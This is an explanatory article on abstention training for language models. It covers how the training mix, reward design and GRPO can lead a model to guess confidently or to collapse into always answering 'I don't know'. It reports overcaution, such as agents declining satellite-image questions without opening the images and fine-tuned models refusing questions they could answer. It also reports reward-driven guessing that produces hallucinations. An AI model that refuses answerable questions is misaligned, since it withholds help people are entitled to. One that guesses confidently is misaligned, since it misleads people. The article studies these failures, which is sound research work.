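# The balance of answerable and unanswerable questions in training, and the collapse into always abstaining

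## What abstention training is and what can go wrong with it

Abstention training teaches a language model to decline a question, usually with a phrase such as "I don't know", when it lacks the knowledge or information to answer correctly. Without this training, a model tends to make up a fluent answer, called a hallucination. Developers fine-tune (further train) an existing model on a mix of questions it should answer and questions it should decline. Depending on the proportions of the mix, the reward for abstaining and the state of the model at the start, the same procedure can produce a model that distinguishes the two kinds of question, one that answers every question, or one that always abstains.

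A competition problem shows the aim of abstention training. Someone writes the consecutive whole numbers from 1 upwards and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The average fixes the length of the original list at 69. Those 69 numbers sum to 2,415 and the remaining 68 sum to 2,408, so the answer is 7. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts at 1, 7 still fits, but so does 37, erased from the run 27 to 44, and the question gives no way to choose between them. A good model answers 7 to the first version and abstains on the second. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) compares one model's responses to the second version after two different courses of training. After ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model assumed without justification that the list held 18 numbers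 and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it noted in its working that both the first number and the length of the list were unknown, and ended with "I don't know".

### Two kinds of question

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the query itself, the model's knowledge, and human values. The third covers harmful requests and is a separate subject. The first two correspond to two classes of question that training has to handle differently.

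A question is unanswerable if nobody could determine the answer from the information it gives. The altered blackboard problem is one example. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes another, in which a dog's owner has a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A careful reader can recognise such a question from its text, and the label "unanswerable" stays valid whichever model is tested.

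A beyond-knowledge question has an answer, but the particular model cannot produce it reliably. The question's wording doesn't show this, so somebody has to run the model on it, preferably several times, and check the results against the known answer. Which questions belong to this class therefore differs from model to model and changes as a model learns. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 38.7% correctly with prompting alone, and 56.3% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. More than one in six of the questions had come within the model's ability, and "I don't know" labels fixed before training would by then have taught it to decline questions it could answer. How far this counts as new knowledge is debatable, since reinforcement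 learning may largely make a model more consistent in giving answers it could already produce occasionally. *KARL* itself treats a question as within reach if at least one of several attempts is correct, which is a more generous test than reliability.

Benchmarks do not always keep the two classes apart. One of AbstentionBench's six scenarios, "stale", contains questions whose answers have changed since the models' training data ended, so whether they are unanswerable depends on the date.

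### Two training routes

In the older, supervised approach, developers write the desired response to each question and train the model to reproduce it, using "I don't know" wherever the model should abstain. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, they must first find out what it knows. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does this by testing the starting model on the training questions. In the version that Gao and colleagues describe, it then relabels the questions the model is uncertain about as "I don't know". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the answer and adds a statement that the model is sure or unsure. Supervised training increases abstention, but Wen and colleagues also report work in which it made models refuse questions they should have answered.

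In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Abstention can be rewarded in two ways. Shi and colleagues label each question as answerable or unanswerable, then give a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question or "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The alternative is a ternary reward, often +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which applies to every question and needs no such labels. With those three values, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the model's probability of being correct is below one half. TruthRL, a method from 2025, is the usual point of comparison for this design.

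Most recent work on abstention combines such rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same question. For a question, the current model samples a group of *G* responses, and the grader gives each a reward *r*. The algorithm then converts every reward into a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

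Finally, it adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that eight samples contain two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, under the ternary reward. The mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.86, so the advantage is about +1.60 for each correct answer, −0.73 for each wrong one and +0.44 for the abstention. Training will encourage the abstention because its reward of zero is above the mean. When all eight responses earn the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

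Training of this kind often carries a second term, the KL anchor, which penalises movement away from the starting model. The algorithm then maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_0(y\mid q)}\right]$$

where π_θ is the current model, π_0 the starting model, *q* the question and *y* a response drawn from the current model. The penalty is zero while the two models agree and grows as the current one comes to favour responses that the starting model found improbable. Its general purpose is to stop the pursuit of reward from wrecking abilities that the model already had. For abstention the hope is more specific: a starting model that answers most questions should pull the trained one back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward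 Gradient* (2026) puts typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05, and argues that the anchor can fail near total abstention, exactly where a developer would want it.

### Never abstaining and always abstaining

Training can go wrong in two opposite directions. A model may stop abstaining altogether, and ordinary reinforcement learning pushes it that way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains why this happens with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Any response without the correct number gets zero reward, so declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right. When Gao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers only, its abstention rate on NaturalQuestions fell from 32.5% to zero. Shi and colleagues tested four models on three sets of unanswerable questions after standard reinforcement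 learning. In eight of the twelve combinations, the model abstained on at most 1% of the questions, and the highest rate was 16%.

AbstentionBench is the broadest measurement of this failure. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and ran 20 models on them. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, but across only two comparisons between a reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model it was built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill against Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 against Qwen 2.5 32B. Other results in the same work support the finding, though. In the Tülu 3 series, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, abstention fell at the stage of reinforcement learning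 with verifiable rewards. Giving s1.1 a larger budget of reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often included doubts but was still followed by a definite answer.

The models in AbstentionBench are now old. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) similarly found that higher reasoning settings reduced abstention in GPT 5.4 on instructions for household and other robots. But the newest models no longer all show the same tendency. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. The models could answer "I abstain from answering" both times. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions with a correct option and 2.1% of those without one. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions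 with a correct option, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 36.1%. Averaged over the eight models, removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points.

Those high rates need careful interpretation, because a model could not necessarily have answered every question that had a valid option. The published rates imply that when Astra answered an intact question, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with somewhat under six in ten for Sol. Astra's caution made its answers more accurate but led it to decline many questions. Wilcox and colleagues also relied on automated checks of their questions, without review by Arctic scientists.

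*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that work with satellite imagery, offers better evidence of plain over-caution. On questions that ask the agent to recognise something in the imagery, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 29.7%, 38.8% and 42.9% of runs respectively, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three of its passes, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Gemini 3 Flash abstained too rarely, in only 5 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. These results don't show how the companies trained their models, so they can't tie either habit to a particular reward or mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

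In research settings, where the training is known, the second failure can become abstention collapse, in which the model abstains on nearly every question, including those it could answer before training.

### How the scores treat a model that always abstains

A model that has collapsed into always abstaining scores 100% on a test made only of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on an ordinary test of knowledge is zero. Whether the collapse is visible therefore depends on the measure used. Let *T*, *U* and *F* be the shares of test questions that a model answers correctly, abstains on and answers wrongly, so that *T* + *U* + *F* = 1. A model that always abstains has *U* = 1 and *T* = *F* = 0.

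Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, 1 − *U*, and it is 0 for a model that always abstains. False abstention means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. A model that always abstains has a false abstention rate of 100%, provided that it could have answered at least one question correctly. Published versions of this rate use different denominators. *Abstain-R1* (2026) counts "I don't know" responses over all answerable questions, while *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts only questions that the same model answers correctly when it has the full supporting text. The second version is closer to the definition, because abstaining on a question that the model would have got wrong is not false abstention.

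Precision on answered questions is *T*/(*T* + *F*), which is undefined (0/0) for a model that answers nothing. In practice, a collapsed model usually still answers a few questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists runs with 99.9% abstention and a precision of 0.000, because the few remaining answers were wrong.

Two composite scores try to balance usefulness against error. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) introduced the reliability score, or Rely, which weights accuracy and truthfulness (the share of questions on which the model is either correct or abstains) by how often the model answers:

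$$\text{Rely} = (1-U)(1-F) + U\,T$$

With *U* = 1 this gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. Zhang and colleagues prefer RA-F1 (Reliability-Aware F1), the harmonic mean of precision on answered questions and accuracy over all questions. It simplifies to 2*T* divided by one plus coverage. An always-abstaining model scores 0 on the simplified form, though the original expression is undefined because the model's precision is undefined.

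The table applies these measures to results that Gao and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions. The last row shows a hypothetical model that always abstains. Coverage, precision and RA-F1 are calculated from their figures. All values are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Coverage | Precision | Rely | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 94.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 39.9 |
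| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 46.4 | 75.2 | 59.8 | 47.7 |
| Always abstaining | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | undefined | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both composite measures expose complete collapse, but they rank the other models differently. The ternary reward produced the best of the three real models by Rely, but the model that never abstains scores clearly higher by RA-F1. Because the three shares sum to 1, Rely reduces to *T* + *U*(1 − *U*), which is accuracy plus a bonus that depends only on how often the model abstains and is largest when it abstains on half the questions. A model can earn this bonus without being able to tell which questions it should abstain on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training with a reward for correct answers only, scores 37.0 on both measures. If a coin toss decided whether it answered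 each question, its expected Rely would rise to 43.5, while its RA-F1 would fall to about 24.7. A gain in Rely is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when to abstain.

The same bonus favors the worse model on a test that contains only unanswerable questions. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) compares a model that abstains on every question with one that wrongly answers half of them. The first model behaves perfectly but gets a Rely score of 0, while the second gets 0.25.

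If a test labels its questions as answerable or unanswerable, scoring the two classes separately avoids most of these problems. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. The balanced F1 of *DeclineCraft* (2026) does not depend on the proportions of the test, but it treats these two extremes differently. It measures attempts at answerable questions, so a model that attempts everything scores two thirds, while one that attempts nothing scores zero. The MM-UPD benchmark, which *Dr. No* also uses, is stricter. Its questions come in pairs, like the two blackboard problems, and a model gets credit only if it answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one.

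## How the share of unanswerable questions moves the decision to abstain

The effect of the training mix is easiest to see in an ideal learner, which estimates every probability correctly from its training data and always gives the response with the highest expected reward. Real models fall short of this ideal, but it shows which behaviour a given mix and reward favour.

### The share as prior odds

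Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a set of questions and labels a share *s* of them, the unanswerable ones, with "I don't know". Before the model reads a particular question, the odds that it is unanswerable are *s* to 1 − *s*. The question's wording, *x*, is evidence that shifts these odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

$$\frac{P(\text{unanswerable}\mid x)}{P(\text{answerable}\mid x)} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{unanswerable})}{P(x\mid \text{answerable})}$$

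The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such wording occurs in the two classes. It stays the same when the share changes, as long as adding or removing questions doesn't change the kinds of question within each class.

If a question's wording is three times as common among answerable questions as among unanswerable ones, the probability that the question is unanswerable still depends on the share of unanswerable questions in training. When that share is 10%, the prior odds that the question is unanswerable are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are 1 to 27, a probability of 3.6%. At a share of 50%, the probability is 25%. At 75%, the prior odds of 3 to 1 exactly cancel the evidence from the wording, and above that "I don't know" is the most likely label even though the wording is more common among answerable questions.

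Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the probabilities of its training targets. Suppose a kind of question is three times as common among the answerable training questions as among the unanswerable ones. If half of all training questions are unanswerable, an ideal learner gives "I don't know" a probability of 25% on questions of this kind. A system that samples its responses will then abstain on about one in four of them. A system that always takes the most likely output will never abstain on them when the unanswerable share is below 75%, and will always abstain when it is above 75%. A small change in the mix near that point can therefore switch the response to the whole group at once.

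The switch to abstaining comes earlier if the model is unsure which answer is right. The 75% figure assumes that all the remaining probability sits on one answer. If three answers are equally plausible and half the training questions are unanswerable, each answer gets 25%, the same as "I don't know", so abstention becomes the most likely single output once the unanswerable share passes one half. Abstention has an advantage because its wording hardly varies, while the possible answers divide the rest of the probability between them. The switch can come later if several answers begin the same way, because models generate text piece by piece.

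### The reward as a threshold

Reinforcement learning makes the decision depend on rewards as well as probabilities. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention ρ, and let *p* be the model's probability of answering correctly. The expected reward for answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which exceeds ρ when

$$p > \frac{\lambda+\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. When abstention has a reward of zero, the threshold becomes λ/(1 + λ), the usual form of Chow's rule in recent work on language models. This equals 0.5 at λ = 1, as in the ternary reward, and 0.82 at λ = 4.5. With the larger penalty, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should abstain, because answering has an expected reward of −0.65. At the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out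 that an optimal strategy may do either, so it never needs to randomise.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting inputs in a pattern-recognition system and related the system's error rate to its rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that if an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of *c*, a classifier should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − *c*. Setting *c* = (1 − ρ)/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above, so the version with a reward for abstaining is Chow's rule on a different scale.

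Different rewards can therefore produce the same decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best decisions unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives the ternary reward with λ of about 5.7. The paper adds that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it estimates its own probability of success accurately.

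Elkan also describes cost tables under which one choice is never needed because the other is at least as good whatever the truth turns out to be. Here, abstaining on everything is optimal if abstention is rewarded at least as much as a correct answer (ρ ≥ 1), and answering everything is optimal if abstention is rewarded no more than a wrong answer (ρ ≤ −λ).

Between those extremes, raising the abstention reward ρ moves the threshold more than raising the error penalty λ by the same amount. Starting from λ = 1 and ρ = 0, raising ρ by 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, while raising λ by 0.5 moves it only to 0.60. Reaching 0.75 by raising λ alone requires λ = 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment called I-CALM as finding that language models are far more sensitive to the abstention reward than to the error penalty. An ideal agent would show some of the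 same imbalance, so this finding isn't by itself a sign that the models reason badly about rewards.

A fixed reward sets one balance between accuracy and coverage, the share of questions answered. An ideal learner answers only the questions on which its probability of success is above the threshold, so its accuracy on those questions is also above the threshold. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a learner with a threshold of 0.5 would answer half the questions and get 75% of those right. A threshold of 0.82 would cut coverage to 18% and raise accuracy to 91%. The Reinforced Hesitation method offers several balances by training a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the relation between penalty and accuracy as idealised behaviour, which a trained model may not match. The theory also assumes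 that a learner can reach the best policy, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that gradient training under the same reward can drift towards refusing every question.

### Kalai and colleagues on the reward for guessing

When wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the confidence threshold for answering is also zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why hallucination persists through later stages of training. They define a binary grader as one that scores each response 0 or 1, with every abstention scoring 0 and at least one response scoring 1. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being right.

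The proof covers beyond-knowledge questions but not unanswerable ones, because it requires some answer to score 1. If every response to an unanswerable question scores 0, guessing scores the same as abstaining, so binary grading gives no reason to abstain. A model that cannot be certain which of the two kinds of question it has been given still does better by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation covers pretraining as well as grading. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns the distribution of a large body of text. They show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or erroneous. Roughly, the model's error rate must be at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if used as a classifier. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the argument implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly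 once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids these errors but fails to reproduce the distribution of its training text.

Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks discourage abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, scores responses with a rubric that may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing hallucinations. The survey doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to this incentive to guess, or how much of any particular model's hallucination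 it causes.

The same incentive exists in training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the binary rewards used in almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning often make models' confidence less accurate and lead them to give more wrong answers in other subject areas.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each test question, along with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Substituting this penalty for λ in Chow's rule gives a threshold of exactly *t*. The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and 9 at *t* = 0.9. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers and explained the penalty in their instructions.

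Stating the penalty in the question matters because one model can then adjust its behaviour and be best at every threshold. If a test doesn't state the penalty, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses will each do better under some penalties and worse under others, so no imperfect model can be best in general. Kalai and colleagues also want to make this change to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few additional hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

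Later experiments suggest that models do not adjust as readily as this requires. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* summarises a test in which models were told the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty rose, but their choices still differed from those that maximised reward. They chose better when the experimenters posed the decision separately, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected value. Training has not solved the problem either. In one experiment, after reinforcement learning with the target in the prompt, decisions did not respond to the target. In another, a single model that received the penalty as an input responded only weakly to it. Models trained for one penalty each did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

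### The tipping share

The share of unanswerable questions and the reward interact most directly when the reward depends on the label. Take the reward that Shi and colleagues used, which pays 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If the model's accuracy on answerable questions is *p*, always answering earns an average of (1 − *s*)*p* and always abstaining earns *s*. Abstaining on everything is therefore the better of the two once

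$$s > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

This tipping share follows from the definition of the reward and is not a published finding. It equals one third when accuracy is 50% and one fifth when accuracy is 25%. Suppose 250 of 1,000 training questions are unanswerable and the model answers a quarter of the other 750 correctly. Always answering earns about 188 points and always abstaining earns 250, even though three quarters of the questions have answers. The tipping share reaches one half only if the model answers every answerable question correctly.

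The tipping share also changes during training. When a model's accuracy improves from 25% to 50%, the tipping share rises from 20% to 33%, so a mix with 25% unanswerable questions favours total abstention at first and answering by the end.

Penalising wrong answers lowers the tipping share. If each wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question, costs λ while the other rewards stay the same, the same comparison gives

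$$s > \frac{p(1+\lambda)-\lambda}{1+p(1+\lambda)}$$

When a model's accuracy on answerable questions, *p*, is 75%, abstaining on every question earns more than answering every question once the share of unanswerable questions, *s*, exceeds 43% with no penalty for wrong answers, 20% with a penalty of λ = 1, and zero with λ = 3. Under an ordinary ternary reward, where abstention earns zero on every question, always abstaining earns more when average accuracy over all questions, (1 − *s*)*p*, falls below λ/(1 + λ). At 75% accuracy and λ = 1, this happens once the share exceeds one third.

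These figures compare always answering with always abstaining, but an ideal learner that can distinguish the two classes need not do either. Under the label-based reward without penalties, the expected reward for abstaining is the probability that the question is unanswerable. The expected reward for answering is the probability that it is answerable multiplied by *p*, the model's accuracy on answerable questions. The learner should therefore abstain when the posterior odds of "unanswerable" exceed *p*. For the question whose wording favors "answerable" by 3 to 1, a model with 50% accuracy should abstain once the share of unanswerable questions passes 60%. The earlier figure of 75% applies only if the model is certain to be right whenever the question has an answer. If the wording gives no evidence at all, the threshold is the tipping share. The risk of collapsing into always abstaining is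 therefore greatest for a model that has not yet learned to tell the two classes apart.

### When the larger class takes every question

Even an ideal learner may abstain on everything if the evidence is too weak. Suppose the evidence never favors a question being answerable by more than *R* to 1, and accuracy on answerable questions is constant at *p*. Under the same reward, total abstention is the best policy once the share of unanswerable questions, *s*, exceeds *pR*/(1 + *pR*). The table gives several thresholds calculated from this formula.

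| Accuracy on answerable questions | No evidence (1 to 1) | At most 3 to 1 | At most 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| 25% | 20% | 43% | 69% |

When a model has better evidence about which questions are answerable, the unanswerable share can be much higher before always abstaining becomes the best policy. At 25% accuracy, an unanswerable share of 40% favours always abstaining if the model cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, but not if the evidence for some questions favours "answerable" by 3 to 1.

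Research on imbalanced classification, where one class has many more examples than the other, has looked for a similar limit. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, calculate it for two classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the larger class outnumbers the smaller by η to 1, the boundary between them shifts by log η towards the smaller class. They place the point at which a Bayes classifier always predicts the majority at

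$$\eta_{\max} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2\kappa}{2}\right)$$

where Δ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, and κ is the number of training examples per feature. With Δ = 2 and κ = 1, the limit is about 7.4 to 1. If abstention were the larger class, that would be a share of 88%.

Their claim that every input goes to the majority beyond this limit is too strong. By their own formula, the classifier still recognises half of the smaller class at η_max, and in their calculated results it recognises between 24% and 34% on average beyond it. A normal distribution has no end point, so some rare inputs always provide enough evidence to overcome the imbalance. A Bayes classifier stops predicting a class entirely only when the evidence for that class is bounded, as the table assumes. The limit is better read as the point beyond which the classifier misclassifies most of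 the smaller class.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also tested trained classifiers on a balanced genomic dataset, removing examples of one class to create ratios of up to 100 to 1. Logistic regression and similar methods recognised 75% to 80% of that class when the data were balanced, but almost none of it by 20 to 1. At 100 to 1, logistic regression recognised none, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, still found a few cases. With 400 training examples, that ratio leaves only about four from the smaller class, so the shortage of data probably contributed as much to these failures as the shifted boundary did.

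Most classifiers in these tests became more precise about the smaller class as they recognised less of it, because they predicted it only when the evidence was strong. An ideal learner that abstains on nearly everything should likewise keep answering the questions it is surest of. But in the collapsed runs that Zhang and colleagues report, the few remaining answers were wrong. There are too few of these answers to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that the model had merely become very cautious.

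### Changing the number of questions or their weight

A developer can change the balance by changing the number of unanswerable questions in the training set or the weight given to each one's loss. The two methods are equivalent for an ideal learner, which minimises the sum of the losses on all examples, because five copies of a question add as much to that sum as one copy with its loss multiplied by five.

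Elkan gives the exact conversion. Suppose that a learning method predicts the positive class whenever its probability reaches *p*₀, usually 0.5, and the developer wants a threshold of *p*\* instead. The number of negative examples, or the weight of each, should be multiplied by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\times\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

If unanswerable questions are the negative class and the model should answer only when a question is at least 82% likely to be answerable, then with *p*₀ = 0.5 the factor is 4.5. A developer with 1,000 unanswerable questions can duplicate them to get 4,500, or count each one 4.5 times. The factor equals the penalty λ that produced the threshold of 0.82 under Chow's rule. If the model gets every answerable question right, adding unanswerable questions and raising the penalty for answering them therefore have the same effect.

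The equivalence can cause problems when the training mix differs from what users ask. Elkan proves a second theorem that converts a probability learned at one base rate into the correct probability at another. Consider a kind of question that is three times as common among unanswerable questions as among answerable ones. After training on an even mix, an ideal learner considers such a question 75% likely to be unanswerable and abstains. If only one in 20 of the users' questions is unanswerable, the correct probability is 13.6%, and the model should usually attempt an answer. The unrepresentative mix has caused a false abstention even though the model learned that mix perfectly.

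Both theorems require the examples within each class to stay representative. Duplicating unanswerable questions at random satisfies this on average, but adding a large batch of maths problems with missing conditions to a set of factual questions does not, because it changes the typical unanswerable question as well as the share of unanswerable questions.

Elkan recommends leaving the training set as it is, estimating probabilities from it and then applying the threshold. He argues that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers or on how decision trees grow. Pruning, which removes branches from a finished tree, is an exception. If all classes but one are rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common class, much as a collapsed language model gives every question the same response.

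The experimental evidence on the equivalence is mixed. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs in one domain. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags. The methods therefore offered the same trade-offs, and none made the classifier better at telling the classes apart.

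Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, are more sceptical. They study routers, which send each input to one of several models, and note that existing methods may do little better than always choosing the model that suits most inputs. They argue that resampling and class penalties lack a strong theoretical justification, since both move the training distribution away from the one that matters, and that the results are inconsistent and depend on extensive tuning.

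This objection matters little for a learner with accurate probabilities, because the developer shifts the distribution deliberately and can reverse the shift using Elkan's second theorem. It matters more for a model that learns imperfectly from limited data. The algorithm also matters. GRPO divides the rewards for a question by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by five has no effect, whereas training on five copies of the question still gives it five times the influence.

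## Supervised fine-tuning: how many "I don't know" targets, and on which questions

In the cases so far, the developer picks the share of unanswerable questions. For questions that have answers the model doesn't know, the share usually depends on how many questions the model gets wrong, because the developer turns those mistakes into abstention examples. A weak model therefore gets more "I don't know" targets than a strong one from the same set of questions.

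### Relabelling the questions that a model misses

The method, called refusal-aware instruction tuning, goes back to R-Tuning, by Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and others. In its basic form, the developer keeps the original answers as targets for questions the starting model answers correctly, uses "I don't know" as the target for those it misses, and fine-tunes the model on the combined set.

R-Tuning labels each question from a single answer, which makes the labels noisy. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the question has a 30% chance of being labelled "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by sampling ten answers to each open-ended question and relabelling it "I don't know" if the fraction of correct answers falls below a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the chance of a wrong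 label in the same example drops to about 5%. For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses the model's probability for the correct option.

Their counts show how a model's error rate sets the balance of answerable and unanswerable questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored below one half on 5,175 of 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and on 42,457 of 87,622 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Relabelling all of these would make 37% of the MMLU questions and 48% of the TriviaQA questions unanswerable.

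The gap is wider between two models that Gao and colleagues tested on Natural Questions. With prompting alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 38.7% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 23.0%. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions and every miss became an abstention example, such examples would make up about 61% of Llama's training data and 77% of Qwen's. After R-Tuning, Llama abstained on 56.8% of the test questions and Qwen on 87.4%. These rates only roughly match the estimated shares, and the version of R-Tuning used relabels questions by the consistency of a model's answers, so the true shares may have differed. But Qwen's higher rate fits the previous section's argument that a system that usually gives its most likely output will produce the larger class more often than that class appears in training.

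The table shows how accuracy changed on Natural Questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used in training. The precision figures are calculated from the published rates. All values are percentages.

| Model and test | Correct before | Correct after | Abstained after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 | 24.8 | 56.8 | 41.2 | 57.4 |
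| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 | 9.3 | 87.4 | 34.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 | 10.3 | 87.8 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 52.6 | 45.0 | 88.8 | 95.6 |

On Natural Questions, both models' precision rose. Random abstention would have left it unchanged, so the models learned something about when to abstain. But Llama lost more than a third of its correct answers, and Qwen lost about 60%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers left accuracy at 40.0% for Llama and 30.1% for Qwen, so the abstention targets caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

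Llama did worse on ARC-Challenge, where it had previously scored above 80%. It declined nearly nine in ten questions, but its precision rose by only 2.5 points, so it was abstaining almost at random. Qwen abstained more than Llama on Natural Questions but far less on ARC-Challenge. A high abstention rate on the kind of question used in training is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will abstain on other kinds.

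### Conflicting labels and stale labels

Zhu and colleagues blame false abstention on two faults in the labels. One, which they call a static conflict, is that nearly identical questions can get opposite targets. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 on one question and 0.49 on a very similar one. With a threshold of 0.5, the first question keeps its answer as the target and the second gets "I don't know". Fine-tuning then pushes the model in opposite directions on inputs it can barely distinguish. If most of the questions in such a group have abstention labels, the model will tend to abstain on all of them.

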